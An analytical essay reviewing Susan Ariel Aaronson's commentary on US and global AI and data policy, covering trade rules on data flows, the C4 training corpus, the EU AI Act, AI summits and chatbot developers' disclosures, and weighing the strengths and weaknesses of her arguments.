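# Susan Ariel Aaronson's op-eds and commentary on US and global AI policy

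## From trade in data to AI policy, 2018 to 2022

Susan Ariel Aaronson is an economic historian and a research professor of international affairs at George Washington University in Washington, DC. She writes about trade, data and, increasingly since 2018, how governments handle artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this work consists of short pieces for general readers. According to her university CV, she has published more than 103 op-eds, in outlets that include Fortune, the Financial Times and Barron's, an American financial weekly.

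Aaronson came to AI through her work on trade. She has a doctorate in economic and business history from Johns Hopkins University, and her early books cover American arguments over trade. *Trade and the American Dream* (1996) is a social history of postwar trade policy, and *Taking Trade to the Streets* (2001) covers public efforts to shape globalization. According to her George Washington University profile, she conceived and directs the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, a research group that maps how countries govern data. She is also a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank that has published many of her longer papers, and a co-principal investigator of TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society. The US National Science Foundation and National Institute of Standards and Technology fund TRAILS.

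Data governance and cross-border data flows are recurring terms in her writing on the subject. Data governance means the laws, rules and practices for how organizations collect, use, share and protect data. The right rules depend on the kind of data, and the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub distinguishes personal data such as birthdates, confidential business data such as payrolls, public data such as a census, and metadata, or "supposedly anonymized" personal data. Cross-border data flows occur, according to Aaronson's chapter *Data Is Different*, when a person, company or government authorizes the transfer of data from the country where it originates to another that may process or use it. A runner who uses the fitness app Strava to compare times with runners abroad depends on such flows. Her writing on AI begins with the choice governments have between protecting these flows in trade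 agreements and restricting them.

### Why trade rules reach AI

In *Data Minefield* (2018), an essay for CIGI, Aaronson argued that AI is a trade policy issue and that no nation can regulate it alone. A machine-learning system needs huge amounts of data, usually from many sources, to find patterns. A translation app that helps a tourist find good *pommes frites* in Paris relies on other people's search queries and on databases elsewhere. Much of this data crosses borders, and because much of it is linked to a commercial transaction, countries are in effect trading it. Trade agreements therefore already govern AI, though Aaronson thought most users didn't know this. She cited a Gallup survey of 3,297 American adults in which 85 percent used at least one of six products that use AI, such as navigation apps and music services.

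The World Trade Organization (WTO) had no rules specifically on data, only provisions that earlier negotiators had written for software and telecommunications services. Those provisions let a government restrict data flows to protect privacy, public morals, public health or national security, as long as the restriction is necessary and proportionate and does not discriminate among WTO members. By December 2017, the only trade agreement with explicit, binding rules on data flows was the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a pact among 11 countries. The United States had withdrawn from its predecessor. The CPTPP makes the free flow of data the default and requires each country to have some privacy rules. It bans requirements to produce or store data on local servers (data localization) and forbids governments from demanding a company's source code.

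That last ban worried Aaronson because the United States wanted to extend it. In the talks to replace the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), US negotiators proposed to bar governments from demanding algorithms as well as source code. But a government may need to examine a company's algorithm that it suspects of discriminating or spreading disinformation. Aaronson saw the proposal as an attempt to use trade rules to protect America's lead in AI. Governments could invoke exceptions, but only if they showed that a measure was necessary and distorted trade as little as possible. She wanted far more clarity about when officials could rely on these exceptions to protect citizens from misused algorithms.

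The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 did extend the ban to algorithms expressed in source code. It also lets regulators and courts demand the code for a specific investigation or proceeding, which addresses part of Aaronson's concern. But she also wanted the wider public to be able to judge whether companies were using algorithms unethically, and this exception helps the public less.

Aaronson compared three ways of assembling the data that AI needs. China attracted foreign AI research with its large population, subsidies and weak privacy enforcement. The United States seemed to be using trade agreements to get data from beyond its own population. The European Union, in her view, had the most balanced approach, because it paired support for AI with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Under the GDPR, people can opt out of advertising that algorithms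 tailor to them. They can also contest legal or similarly significant decisions that algorithms make about them and ask for a human to step in. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of 20 million euros or 4 percent of its global revenue, whichever is higher. Aaronson reported warnings that the regulation would raise the cost of AI and lower its accuracy, and she acknowledged that it could undermine Europe's ability to innovate.

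The European case is a problem for her main claim, though. The GDPR covers any company that handles EU citizens' data, wherever the company is based, so one jurisdiction set terms for a good part of the world's AI business without a treaty. "No nation alone" fits Canada, the country she was mainly advising, much better than it fits a market the size of the EU. Canada had strong AI researchers but only 38 million people to supply data, so it needed trade agreements to build larger pools of data and had to reassure its citizens about privacy as it did so.

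Her boldest suggestion was that countries that supply personal data but have little AI industry could require companies to pay for the data. The most populous countries would have the leverage to insist, and a government might thereby change which countries have a comparative advantage in AI. Whether this would work depends on how much companies need any one country's data, since a developer that can train a system just as well on free data from elsewhere has little reason to pay. A payment rule would also be hard to reconcile with trade agreements that make the free flow of data the default.

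### AI as a global public good

On 11 February 2019 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", launching what his administration called the American AI Initiative. The order directed federal agencies to promote basic research, reduce barriers to innovation and train AI technologists. Agencies also had to look for ways to make federal data more accessible for AI, as JURIST's *President Trump and the Myth of American AI* (2019) noted. In *The American AI Initiative*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, welcomed the order as a critical first step but found it short on specifics and without funding. One clause, reprinted by ACM SIGAI, a computing society's group on AI, commits the United States to opening foreign markets for American AI "while protecting our technological advantage".

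Aaronson thought these two aims conflicted. In a short newspaper piece, *The Trump administration's approach to artificial intelligence is not that smart*, she wrote that Washington was sending mixed messages: officials worked on ethical guidelines and proposed more research funding, but they discouraged foreign involvement when they should have been fostering international standards. She made the case at length in *America's uneven approach to AI and its consequences* (2020), a chapter for the Foreign Policy Association's *Great Decisions* series.

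The chapter's premise is that AI is a global public good, which she defines as something whose benefits or costs could reach all countries, people and generations. Her example is OceanMind, a non-profit that detects overfishing by using satellite data and AI to compare ships' movements with historical patterns. Private firms make most AI, and markets alone will not spread it evenly around the world. AI is also more likely to serve everyone if its developers can use diverse, accurate data and if researchers from many countries compete and check one another's work. She therefore concluded that a government weakens its AI sector when it tries to protect it by closing it off.

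By this measure, the administration had a mixed record. Aaronson credited it with joining 41 other countries in May 2019 in support of an agreement on trustworthy AI at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and with being the first government to put language on public data into trade agreements. The US–Japan digital agreement of October 2019 encourages each side to publish government data in machine-readable form, but does not require it.

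The debit side was longer:

- The administration restricted work and student visas, which shrank an already limited pool of AI researchers.
- The Commerce Department considered export controls on AI, and in September 2019 its officials said they would write some of them under an emergency procedure that skips public comment, the process by which an agency invites written views before it acts. Aaronson thought this appeared to contradict America's commitment to democratic governance of AI.
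- In October 2019 the administration blacklisted eight Chinese companies for allegedly using AI to monitor Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom China was detaining in large numbers. It did so without first agreeing on a strategy with its allies.
- The country still had no national data protection law, so people abroad who used American AI services had weak protection too.

Aaronson also criticized the administration for not inviting ethicists or workers' associations to its outreach events, even though its AI plans had sections on workers and on ethics. She later made the question of whom governments consult on AI policy one of her main subjects.

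Aaronson recommended that the US government restrict research collaboration only where it had identified a threat to national security. She also recommended that it require companies to disclose how they use data, when they use AI and how they invest in it, and that it work with bodies such as the World Bank and the OECD to help other countries write national plans for regulating and exchanging data.

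Aaronson's argument relies heavily on calling AI a public good, but the term fits only loosely. Economists usually reserve it for goods that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be excluded from using. AI companies can exclude people through prices, patents and secrecy. Aaronson instead defines a public good by how far its effects spread, so her claim is more an argument about how governments should treat AI than a description of what kind of good it is.

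The first recommendation is the hardest to apply. Aaronson quotes an American general who compared AI to electricity rather than to a weapons system, and she takes this as a reason for openness. An official worried about China could draw the opposite lesson and identify a threat almost everywhere, since the same technology serves hospitals and armies. The case of the eight Chinese companies shows the difficulty. Aaronson acknowledged the human rights motive and noted that facial recognition also has good uses. She regretted both the lost research ties and the failure to act with allies, but a blacklist that allies had joined would have cut more of those ties.

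### Renting data for wicked problems

The 2020 chapter opens with the state of the oceans, which Aaronson calls a wicked problem, meaning a problem with many causes, such as climate change, that no one knows how to solve without creating other problems. On 13 July 2020 she proposed an agency for such problems in "Why We Need a Wicked ProblemsAgency", published in The Hill, a Washington political newspaper. She set out a detailed design in a 2023 CIGI paper, *Could a Global "Wicked Problems Agency" Incentivize Data Sharing?*

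In the 2023 design, the agency is an international organisation that operates in the cloud and focuses on analysis rather than delivering services. It would urge companies, governments, civil society groups and individuals to share many types of data, including personal data if the holders could anonymize and protect it, which Aaronson calls "a big if". Researchers from different countries and disciplines would combine the data sets and look for patterns that no single holder could see. The agency would rent the data from whoever controls it and would have to guard it against theft and manipulation.

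Payment matters because other inducements have not been enough. Organisations that share data may find errors in it, improve their reputation or recruit better staff, and many companies already run "data for good" programs. But those programs depend on the goodwill of managers, who may lose interest when business is bad, so Aaronson wants to appeal to greed as well as guilt. She cites OECD estimates that data access and sharing could produce benefits worth 1 to 2.5 percent of GDP when private data is included, and up to 4 percent in a few studies. She treats these figures with caution because economists have only begun to learn how to value data.

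*Wicked Problems Might Inspire Greater Data Sharing* (2022), an earlier version of the paper posted by George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics, names two main obstacles. Governments see data as a national commercial asset, and the companies and civil society groups that collect data see it as their own property. The 2023 paper adds public distrust. In a 2019 Pew survey, 49 percent of Americans were comfortable with data sharing to assess terrorist threats, but only 25 percent thought makers of smart speakers should give recordings to the police for criminal investigations. As a reason for the distrust, Aaronson cites a 2022 Human Rights Watch report that Hungary's government had collected data from people applying for public services and used it to send them the ruling party's campaign messages.

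Rent addresses the companies' objection better than the governments'. A state that withholds data for strategic reasons is unlikely to change its mind for a fee. Pricing is a problem even with companies, since Aaronson says that many do not know what data they hold or what it is worth. Such a company may offer only data it is sure has no commercial value. Some wicked problems also persist because people disagree about who should bear the costs, and better analysis can inform that disagreement but not settle it. Aaronson wants the agency to reduce such problems and does not promise that it would solve them.

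### Personal data and national security

On 12 August 2020, a month after the piece in The Hill, Barron's published Aaronson's "Weak Data Protection Puts National Security at Risk". Six days earlier, the Trump administration had used emergency economic powers to ban transactions with the parent companies of TikTok and WeChat, two Chinese-owned apps (Sacks, 2020, *Addressing the Data Security Risks of US-China Technology Entanglement*).

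Aaronson had already taken a position on such measures in January, when the hub published a piece whose title summarizes her argument, "Targeting TikTok, Grindr and FaceApp is not enough: the US needs to lay down the law on data privacy for tech firms" (2020). Her study *Data Is Dangerous* (2020) compared how the United States, Canada and Germany see the danger. Canadian and German officials worried about where companies store and process data, often with American cloud providers, and wanted their own countries' laws to apply to it there. Aaronson found that large stores of personal data create security risks whether a government or a firm holds them, and that policy makers in all three countries had responded to a global risk with nationalistic remedies.

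The case for a general privacy law is that banning one app doesn't protect similar data that other companies hold. If American companies may collect and sell people's locations and browsing histories, a foreign government has other ways to get that data. A law that limits collection leaves less to buy or steal, but a capable intelligence service could still break into whatever remained, so the law could not wholly replace targeted restrictions. The US government went on to favour targeted restrictions. In her later paper on privacy, national security and data flows, Aaronson describes executive orders restricting the sale and transfer of several types of data to China and other adversaries. These orders came after the Biden administration dropped its support for free data flows at the WTO in October 2023, a decision that Aaronson (2023) called a mistake.

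### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

President Joe Biden's administration made its first broad statement on AI on 4 October 2022, when the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, issued its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The 73-page document, as Strategic Finance reported, was meant to guide the design and use of automated systems so that they "protect the rights of the American public". TechRadar lists its five principles, which come down to the following:

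| Principle | What people should be able to expect |
|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Protection from systems that are dangerous or do not work |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Fair treatment by automated systems |
| Data privacy | Limits on the collection of their data, and a say in its use |
| Notice and explanation | Knowledge that a system is in use, and of how it affects them |
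| Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | A person to turn to instead of the machine, where appropriate |

None of this was binding. The Blueprint created no new duties for companies and no penalties.

Aaronson responded in Barron's on 12 October with "Biden's New AI Policy Falls Short on a Key Problem". In *How to Read the White House's Blueprint* (2022), Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, was more positive and called the document a major step. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped to write it, defended its design in an interview for Tech Policy Press, *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). He disputed that it was aimed only at the federal government. He also said the drafters chose the term "automated systems" on purpose because the harm to people does not depend on what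 counts as AI, and what counted in October might change by November. OpenAI released ChatGPT that month, on 30 November.

Critics at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, focused on enforcement. In *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, they called the document a "nonbinding roadmap" and questioned how it would lead to any reprimand for harmful uses. Venkatasubramanian's point about scope does not answer this objection, because a company can ignore a nonbinding principle, even one that covers every automated system in the country.

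The Blueprint's record is more mixed when judged by the standards Aaronson set in her 2020 chapter. The White House had spent a year consulting the public, an improvement on the industry summits she had complained about. The principle of notice and explanation resembles her call for companies to disclose when they use AI, but she had wanted the government to require disclosure. The Blueprint set out what privacy Americans should expect, but the country still lacked the national privacy law she thought trust in AI depended on. Its declared purpose was also domestic, whereas she had been arguing since 2018 that governments must write AI's rules together because AI runs on data from many countries.

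She next studied what governments do after they announce a policy. For a CIGI paper of March 2023, she examined the government AI programs listed on the OECD's policy website. According to a summary by the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub (2024), she found that governments had evaluated fewer than one percent of them. Some links did not work, and for some programs she could find no evidence that the government had acted. The same year she returned to data governance, complaining that US policy makers did not see it as a way to regulate AI.

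## Generative AI and scraped data, from 2023

Aaronson made that complaint in *How to Regulate AI? Start With the Data*, an op-ed that Barron's published on 15 June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT is generative AI, which produces text, images or other content after training on very large data sets. Developers collect much of the training text by web scraping, the automated copying of data from websites.

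In the op-ed, which TRAILS reprinted in full, Aaronson wrote that few developers say what data they trained their systems on. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the data is complete, consistent or accurate, and they do not know its provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was obtained and changed. Without that information, users cannot know whether to trust a system's output. She concluded that Congress should start with data when it regulates AI.

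### What the C4 study found

Her evidence came from an investigation that The Washington Post (2023) published in April. The Post examined C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of web text that Google filtered and used to train its T5 model. Facebook also used C4 to train LLaMA. The text came from an April 2019 scrape by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies samples of the web. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI re-created C4 and gave the Post a list of its websites, which numbered about 15 million after the newspaper merged duplicates.

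The Post categorized the sites it could and ranked them by how much text each supplied. B-ok.org, a market for pirated e-books that the US Justice Department later seized, ranked 190th. The US government had identified at least 27 other sites on the list as markets for piracy or counterfeits. Two of the top 100 sites held copies of the Colorado and Florida voter rolls. The copyright symbol appeared in the text more than 200 million times. Google had filtered the text with a list of 402 English terms and one emoji, but "swastika", which was on the list, still appeared more than 72,000 times.

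The copyright figure is a poor measure of how much protected work C4 contains, because one page can carry the copyright symbol several times and copyright covers a text whether or not the symbol appears. The voter rolls were already public records, so the complaint about them is that someone used them in a way the voters had never agreed to.

In her op-ed, Aaronson calls C4 both a data set and a "large learning model", but it is only a data set. Developers produce models by training them on data sets. The difference matters for regulation because deleting a voter's name from C4 does not change the models already trained on it.

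C4 was also unusually easy to inspect, so it is an odd example of secrecy. *Data Disquiet* (2024), Aaronson's longer CIGI paper, has better evidence for her complaint. In 2018 OpenAI named a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books as training data, but in its 2023 paper on GPT-4 it declined to describe how it had built its data set, citing competition and safety. Meta reported that 67 percent of the data for its first LLaMA model came from Common Crawl and 15 percent from C4. For the next version it disclosed only "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Some companies may not have records to disclose. Experts told the Post that many do not document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal or copyrighted material.

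The argument that provenance leads to trust is weaker. A chatbot predicts likely words, so it can produce a false statement even from accurate sources. Aaronson herself attributes such errors to bad data, wrong assumptions in the model, or both. Users will often learn more about a system's reliability by testing its answers than by reading a list of its sources. But provenance records are essential for finding out whether the developer had a right to the data and whose personal details it contains, because testing the answers won't show either.

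### Whether data governance already works

Aaronson wrote in the op-ed that data governance is "clearly an effective way to regulate AI". As evidence, she cited the right not to be subject to automated decisions without explicit consent, which people have in the EU and more than 30 other countries.

The European right, Article 22 of the GDPR, is narrower than that. It covers only significant decisions that a machine makes alone, such as refusing a loan. Even those decisions don't require consent if they are necessary for a contract or authorized by law. The article doesn't cover most chatbot answers, and it governs how an organization uses a system rather than what data went into it. The number of countries with such a right is evidence only that legislators like the idea. To show that the right works, Aaronson would have needed evidence that people use it or that companies changed their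 systems because of it.

Aaronson could have used a better example, Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority imposed the ban in March 2023 on suspicion that ChatGPT violated the GDPR, and lifted it after OpenAI announced a set of privacy controls. Data law thus changed the conduct of a leading AI company within weeks, though the authority's demands, which included an age check for minors and a new legal basis for processing Italians' data, did not make OpenAI reveal its sources. In undated slides titled *The Data Governance Gaps*, Aaronson states her thesis more carefully, arguing that data governance is an effective route to governing generative AI if policy makers can address the gaps in it.

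### Three requests to Congress

Aaronson first asked for a national law on personal data, with clear rights for the people the data describes, duties for those who collect it, and a public body in charge. A House committee approved a privacy bill in July 2022, and lawmakers introduced another, the American Privacy Rights Act, in 2024, but neither reached a vote of the full House. Either bill would have done little about the voter rolls in C4, because both exempted publicly available information. About twenty states have general privacy laws of their own.

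Her second request was that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which decides what companies must tell investors, write rules on how firms acquire, collect and use data for AI. She also wanted it to recommend that a board member and senior managers monitor the firm's use of AI. She argued that inaccurate or unfair data is "material", the legal term for information that a reasonable investor would consider important, because it puts a firm's investors at risk as well as the public. She cited the SEC's treatment of cyber threats as a precedent. Six weeks later the SEC adopted binding rules on reporting cyber incidents, but it has not adopted equivalent rules for AI data, and listed companies still report on AI under their general duty to disclose material risks.

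In 2023 such a rule would have missed much of the industry. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were publicly traded and filed regular reports with the SEC, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Stability AI were not and did not. A rule might have reached OpenAI indirectly through Microsoft, its largest investor, if it had covered the data behind products a company buys from others. Aaronson conceded in 2024 that corporate governance rules do not cover privately held firms or government entities. She nevertheless extended the proposal to have firms report on their data every quarter and outside auditors check its provenance and how the firm had tested it. Materiality is another limit, since a company can reasonably decide that a flaw in its data matters little to shareholders even when it matters a great deal to the people the data describes.

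The third request was that Congress re-examine the legality of scraping. Aaronson wrote that it should at least consider whether AI firms that scrape should need a government license and have to check their data for consistency, completeness and veracity. She accepted that US courts had found scraping legal, but this conflates access with copying. Some courts had held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, does not apply to public websites. Those rulings settle whether a scraper may visit a page, but not whether it may copy the page to train a commercial product. That is a copyright question and depends on fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of protected work. As of June 2023, no US court had decided whether fair use covers the training of generative AI.

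The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI and the Commons* makes a serious case for leaving scraping alone. It argues that people must remain free to study existing works, including by machine, in order to make new ones, and that creators should at most have a right to opt out. Copyright lasts so long, and so few works have an owner who actively manages them, that requiring consent would put much of human culture out of reach.

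Licensing would also be expensive. Checking each of C4's 15 million sites for one minute would take one person 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years, and the Post reported that OpenAI had started with up to 40 times as much scraped data for GPT-3. Software and sampling would cut the cost, but a large company could afford the rest far more easily than a university or a start-up could. Aaronson worried that a few large firms were capturing the world's data and the profits from it, and such a license could well entrench them. *Data Disquiet* does not recommend licensing of this kind.

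In its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), the News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' group, complains that scraping and its uses deprive its members of the chance to license their own work. The group welcomes Common Crawl's commitment to obey robots.txt, a file that sites can post to tell crawlers to stay away. According to figures Aaronson cites, 306 of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked OpenAI's crawler in 2023, but only 28 blocked Anthropic's. The file works only on crawlers that obey it, and it has no effect on text they have already copied.

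Congress has left the copyright question to the courts. In June 2025, one federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Another judge ruled for Meta that month because the authors suing it had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. He suggested that better evidence could win a similar case. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight US copyright cases against AI companies, reports that there were 142 such cases by September 2026. He also reports that the US government had just filed a statement in the litigation against OpenAI supporting the view that training is fair use, though the statement does not bind the judge.

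The Anthropic ruling supports Aaronson's emphasis on provenance more than anything in her op-ed does. The court accepted the company's use of the books but ruled against it over how it had obtained some of them, and an outsider could not have known which ones those were without a record of the company's sources.

### From the op-ed to *Data Disquiet*

In August 2023, Aaronson expanded the op-ed into a working paper, *Data Dysphoria*, and then into *Data Disquiet*, which CIGI published in March 2024. Her main criticism by then was that governments regulate data by type, with separate rules for personal, copyrighted and public data, while a training set mixes all three. A single web forum post can be both personal data and copyrighted text. She wanted governments to regulate by objective instead, and to aim for data sets that are accurate, complete, representative, transparent and accountable.

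Some of these objectives are hard to apply to text from the whole web. Novels and political arguments belong in a language model's training data, but it makes little sense to call them accurate. Representativeness is clearer, but *Data Disquiet* points to a problem in achieving it. In 2022, 34 percent of the world's population had never used the internet, and in Africa only 40 percent of people were using it. A scrape will contain little from people who are not online, even if the developer is honest about its sources.

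The paper also discusses the volunteers who contribute to open websites, whom the op-ed had left out. When Reddit, a discussion site, began charging outside developers for access to its data in June 2023, unpaid moderators of thousands of its forums protested. The charges cut off software they relied on. Aaronson asked whether AI developers should pay such sites and whether contributors should get a share. She found no country that had addressed either question. She feared that contributors would stop posting, leaving less information for everyone, including AI developers.

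She found governments abroad moving in opposite directions. Japan and Singapore had changed their copyright laws to let developers mine text and data without permission, though Japan excludes uses that unreasonably harm the copyright holder. China's August 2023 rules require companies offering generative AI to the public to use lawful sources, obtain consent for personal data and take steps to make their training data more truthful and diverse. Aaronson judged that China had done more than any other country to connect data governance with AI governance, though she also cited analysts who found its rules vague or impractical. Because scrapers copy from many countries at once, she thought governments would have to work together to decide whether scraping is legal.

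### The EU AI Act and training data

Aaronson comments on the EU's AI Act in pieces on other subjects. When EU negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, she criticized the United States, where states were starting to write their own AI rules. She said in IDDP's *Europe's AI Act Draws Attention to Congress' Timeline for Action* (2023) that state-by-state legislation would be "terrible" because it "undermines trust in the United States". In *Data Disquiet*, she wrote that the Act sets out how developers can build more accurate and trustworthy data sets and requires documentation of provenance for high-risk systems. Eight months later, in *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* (2024), she listed it among the efforts to govern AI that "say relatively little about data".

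The Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to record where their data came from and check it for bias. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices.

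Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had to publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. They have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before then. The European Commission has been able to fine violators since August 2026. *Data Disquiet* describes the duties of "high-impact foundation models" but cites the articles on high-risk systems, blurring the distinction between the two groups.

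Her remark that the Act barely addresses data is therefore too strong, though it fits the chatbots that concerned her most. Their developers must disclose some information about their data, but the accuracy and representativeness requirements apply only to high-risk systems.

While the EU was still drafting the disclosure duty, Techdirt (2023) objected that developers would have to summarize "half the internet" and often could not tell whether a text was under copyright. The Commission's template, one of the guidelines discussed in Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), largely meets this objection. A developer describes its main data sets and lists the top 10 percent of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. For C4, that would be about 1.5 million domains, including the pirate library b-ok.org but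 not the message board 4chan, which the Post ranked below four million.

The summary matters because European copyright law lets developers mine text commercially unless the owner opts out. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* explains that owners can hardly enforce an opt-out if they do not know what is in a training set. In *Copyright and AI training data*, Buick (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough. The courts have yet to agree on what a copyright owner could do with the information. In *AI in EU Law*, Hacker (2026) contrasts two rulings from November 2025. A London court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on, while a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics.

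The nearest American equivalent is a California law, in effect since January 2026, that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law covers much of what Aaronson wanted developers to disclose, but it applies the state-level approach she had called terrible.

### What four chatbot developers disclose

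With Michael Moreno, a research associate at George Washington University, Aaronson then examined what companies say about themselves. Their first version, *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025), covered OpenAI, Google, Elon Musk's company xAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. For part of it, they counted 24 terms, such as "responsible", "safety" and "human rights", in the companies' technical reports, leaving out xAI because it published its report too late. The terms and their variants made up 391 of about 97,900 words, or 0.4 percent, which the paper misstates as .004 percent. "Human rights" did not appear.

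The later study, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), examined the same four companies but narrowed the subject to users' rights and welfare. Aaronson and Moreno read the companies' websites, terms of use and technical documents. They also asked an older and a newer chatbot from each company five questions about self-harm, abuse and the use of personal data.

They judged that Google and OpenAI do more to protect users than xAI or DeepSeek, but could not tell whether the protections work. The technical documents contained little about risks to individual users. None of the four companies' websites named anyone responsible for its AI, although Aaronson had called in 2023 for oversight by a board member and senior managers. All four companies required users to opt out if they did not want their data used for training and, according to DeepSeek's newer chatbot,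 its users had to do so by email.

The chatbots' answers are weak evidence of what the companies do. A chatbot can't reliably report how it was trained, as Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge, and the answers conflicted. GPT-4o said OpenAI trains on conversations only if users opt in, while GPT-5 said OpenAI may do so unless they opt out. DeepSeek's older model denied that the company trains on users' personal data, but its newer model said the company does. Aaronson and Moreno's summary states that both OpenAI's and xAI's chatbots denied using personal data, which contradicts their own account of GPT-5's answer. As evidence that the denials were false, they cite two news reports whose headlines concern private conversations appearing in search results, which is a different problem from training.

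The website and document comparisons are more reliable because anyone can check them. Aaronson and Moreno recommend that governments require annual evaluations by independent experts and make each developer name a person who must respond to users' documented concerns. They would also bar public agencies from buying chatbots from companies with poor records of protecting users. Unlike her SEC proposal, this ban would cover private companies as well as listed ones, but it would have little effect on developers that don't sell to governments.

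## Summits, trade rules and national AI spending, from late 2023

Aaronson had argued since 2018 that no nation could regulate AI alone, and in late 2023 governments began meeting to discuss its dangers. On 31 October, the day before the first global AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England, Barron's published her op-ed "AI Safety Is a Real Problem. The U.K ...".

### What the UK summit produced

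The British government focused the agenda narrowly on the safety of the most advanced foundation models, the adaptable systems behind chatbots and many other products (Center for Strategic and International Studies, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*). The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but Fortune (2023) reported that it also listed privacy, bias, transparency and data protection among the problems to address.

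Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, would let governments test their models before release. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, noted that Sunak gave few details. Several developers, including Meta, also published their safety policies. The blog post *On the UK Summit* welcomed their publication because outsiders could now compare the policies and press for better ones.

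Binding regulation was not among the summit's goals, according to Quartz. The declaration fell short of what Aaronson had asked of Congress that June, since it did not require any developer to disclose its training data. It said civil society should help make AI safe, but civil society groups complained that the organizers had shut them out.

Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, viewed the summit favourably but conceded that the British had not come close to solving every problem. Six months after the summit, leading AI scientists judged progress since then insufficient, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). By the Paris summit of February 2025, the hosts had turned from safety to what RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* called "boosterism". The United States and Britain refused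 to sign the closing statement. Britain complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance", according to the Taipei Times (2025).

The summit's most durable result was Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which still tests advanced models. The institute lets the British government check what developers say about their products, but it cannot make developers follow its advice.

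### The US reversal on data flows

In October 2023, while Britain prepared its summit, the United States told negotiators at the WTO's e-commerce talks that it no longer supported proposals to protect cross-border data flows, limit data localization and stop governments from demanding source code. It had long promoted such rules internationally. Congress and several agencies were then considering new rules for large technology companies, and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements, said the country needed "policy space" to regulate them.

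Aaronson objected to the reversal in "The U.S.-led digital trade world order is under attack", which Fortune published on 13 December and TRAILS reprinted. She thought it would damage American credibility. The Clinton administration had endorsed the free flow of information in 1997, and in November 2023, weeks after the reversal, the United States was still promising to work with Japan on data flows. She also thought openness had helped the American economy by giving its companies data and exposing them to competitors such as TikTok. She believed the government could regulate the technology giants without giving up on data flows.

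She added that American developers could improve generative AI only with more and better data, and that this required many nations to agree on rules at the WTO. This is her weakest argument. Developers have since improved their models greatly without such an agreement. A rule on data flows mainly protects transfers that a company already has the right to make, such as sending customer records from a foreign branch to headquarters. Such a rule doesn't make the data more accurate, and scrapers were already copying public websites abroad without one.

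The best defence of the reversal comes partly from Aaronson's own earlier work. In 2018 she worried that a trade rule barring governments from demanding algorithms would stop officials from investigating discrimination, and the source code proposal was a rule of this kind. Trade agreements allow exceptions, but governments have seldom qualified for them in WTO disputes. Congress had passed neither a general privacy law nor an AI law, so agreeing to binding trade rules first would have limited any such laws it wrote later. The reversal also restricted no data by itself, because the United States had only stopped asking other countries for a commitment.

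Saeed (2024), a former American diplomat, answers in *The Biden Digital Trade Policy That Wasn't* that such agreements already leave governments room to set their own policy. She points out that the United States had accepted the same three principles in its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. In her account, the administration really acted because it believed that the size of the technology companies was itself harmful. The precedent is a good one, but a promise to two neighbours exposes a country to far fewer challenges than a promise to the roughly 90 governments in the WTO talks.

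Most of those governments settled on a text in July 2024 that left out all three proposals, and the United States did not endorse it. The second Trump administration has again pressed other countries to let data flow to American companies, but through bilateral deals and the threat of tariffs. Indonesia, for example, agreed in 2025 to give companies certainty that they could transfer personal data to the United States. The United States kept its own limits on sending Americans' data to China. Its current position therefore favours data flows more than Biden's did, but does not provide the common rules Aaronson wanted.

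### AI as the "new steel"

In the July 2024 Fortune op-ed *AI could become the 'new steel' as overcapacity risk goes unnoticed*, Aaronson (2024) warned that governments might together pay for more AI than there is demand for, which she calls AI overcapacity.

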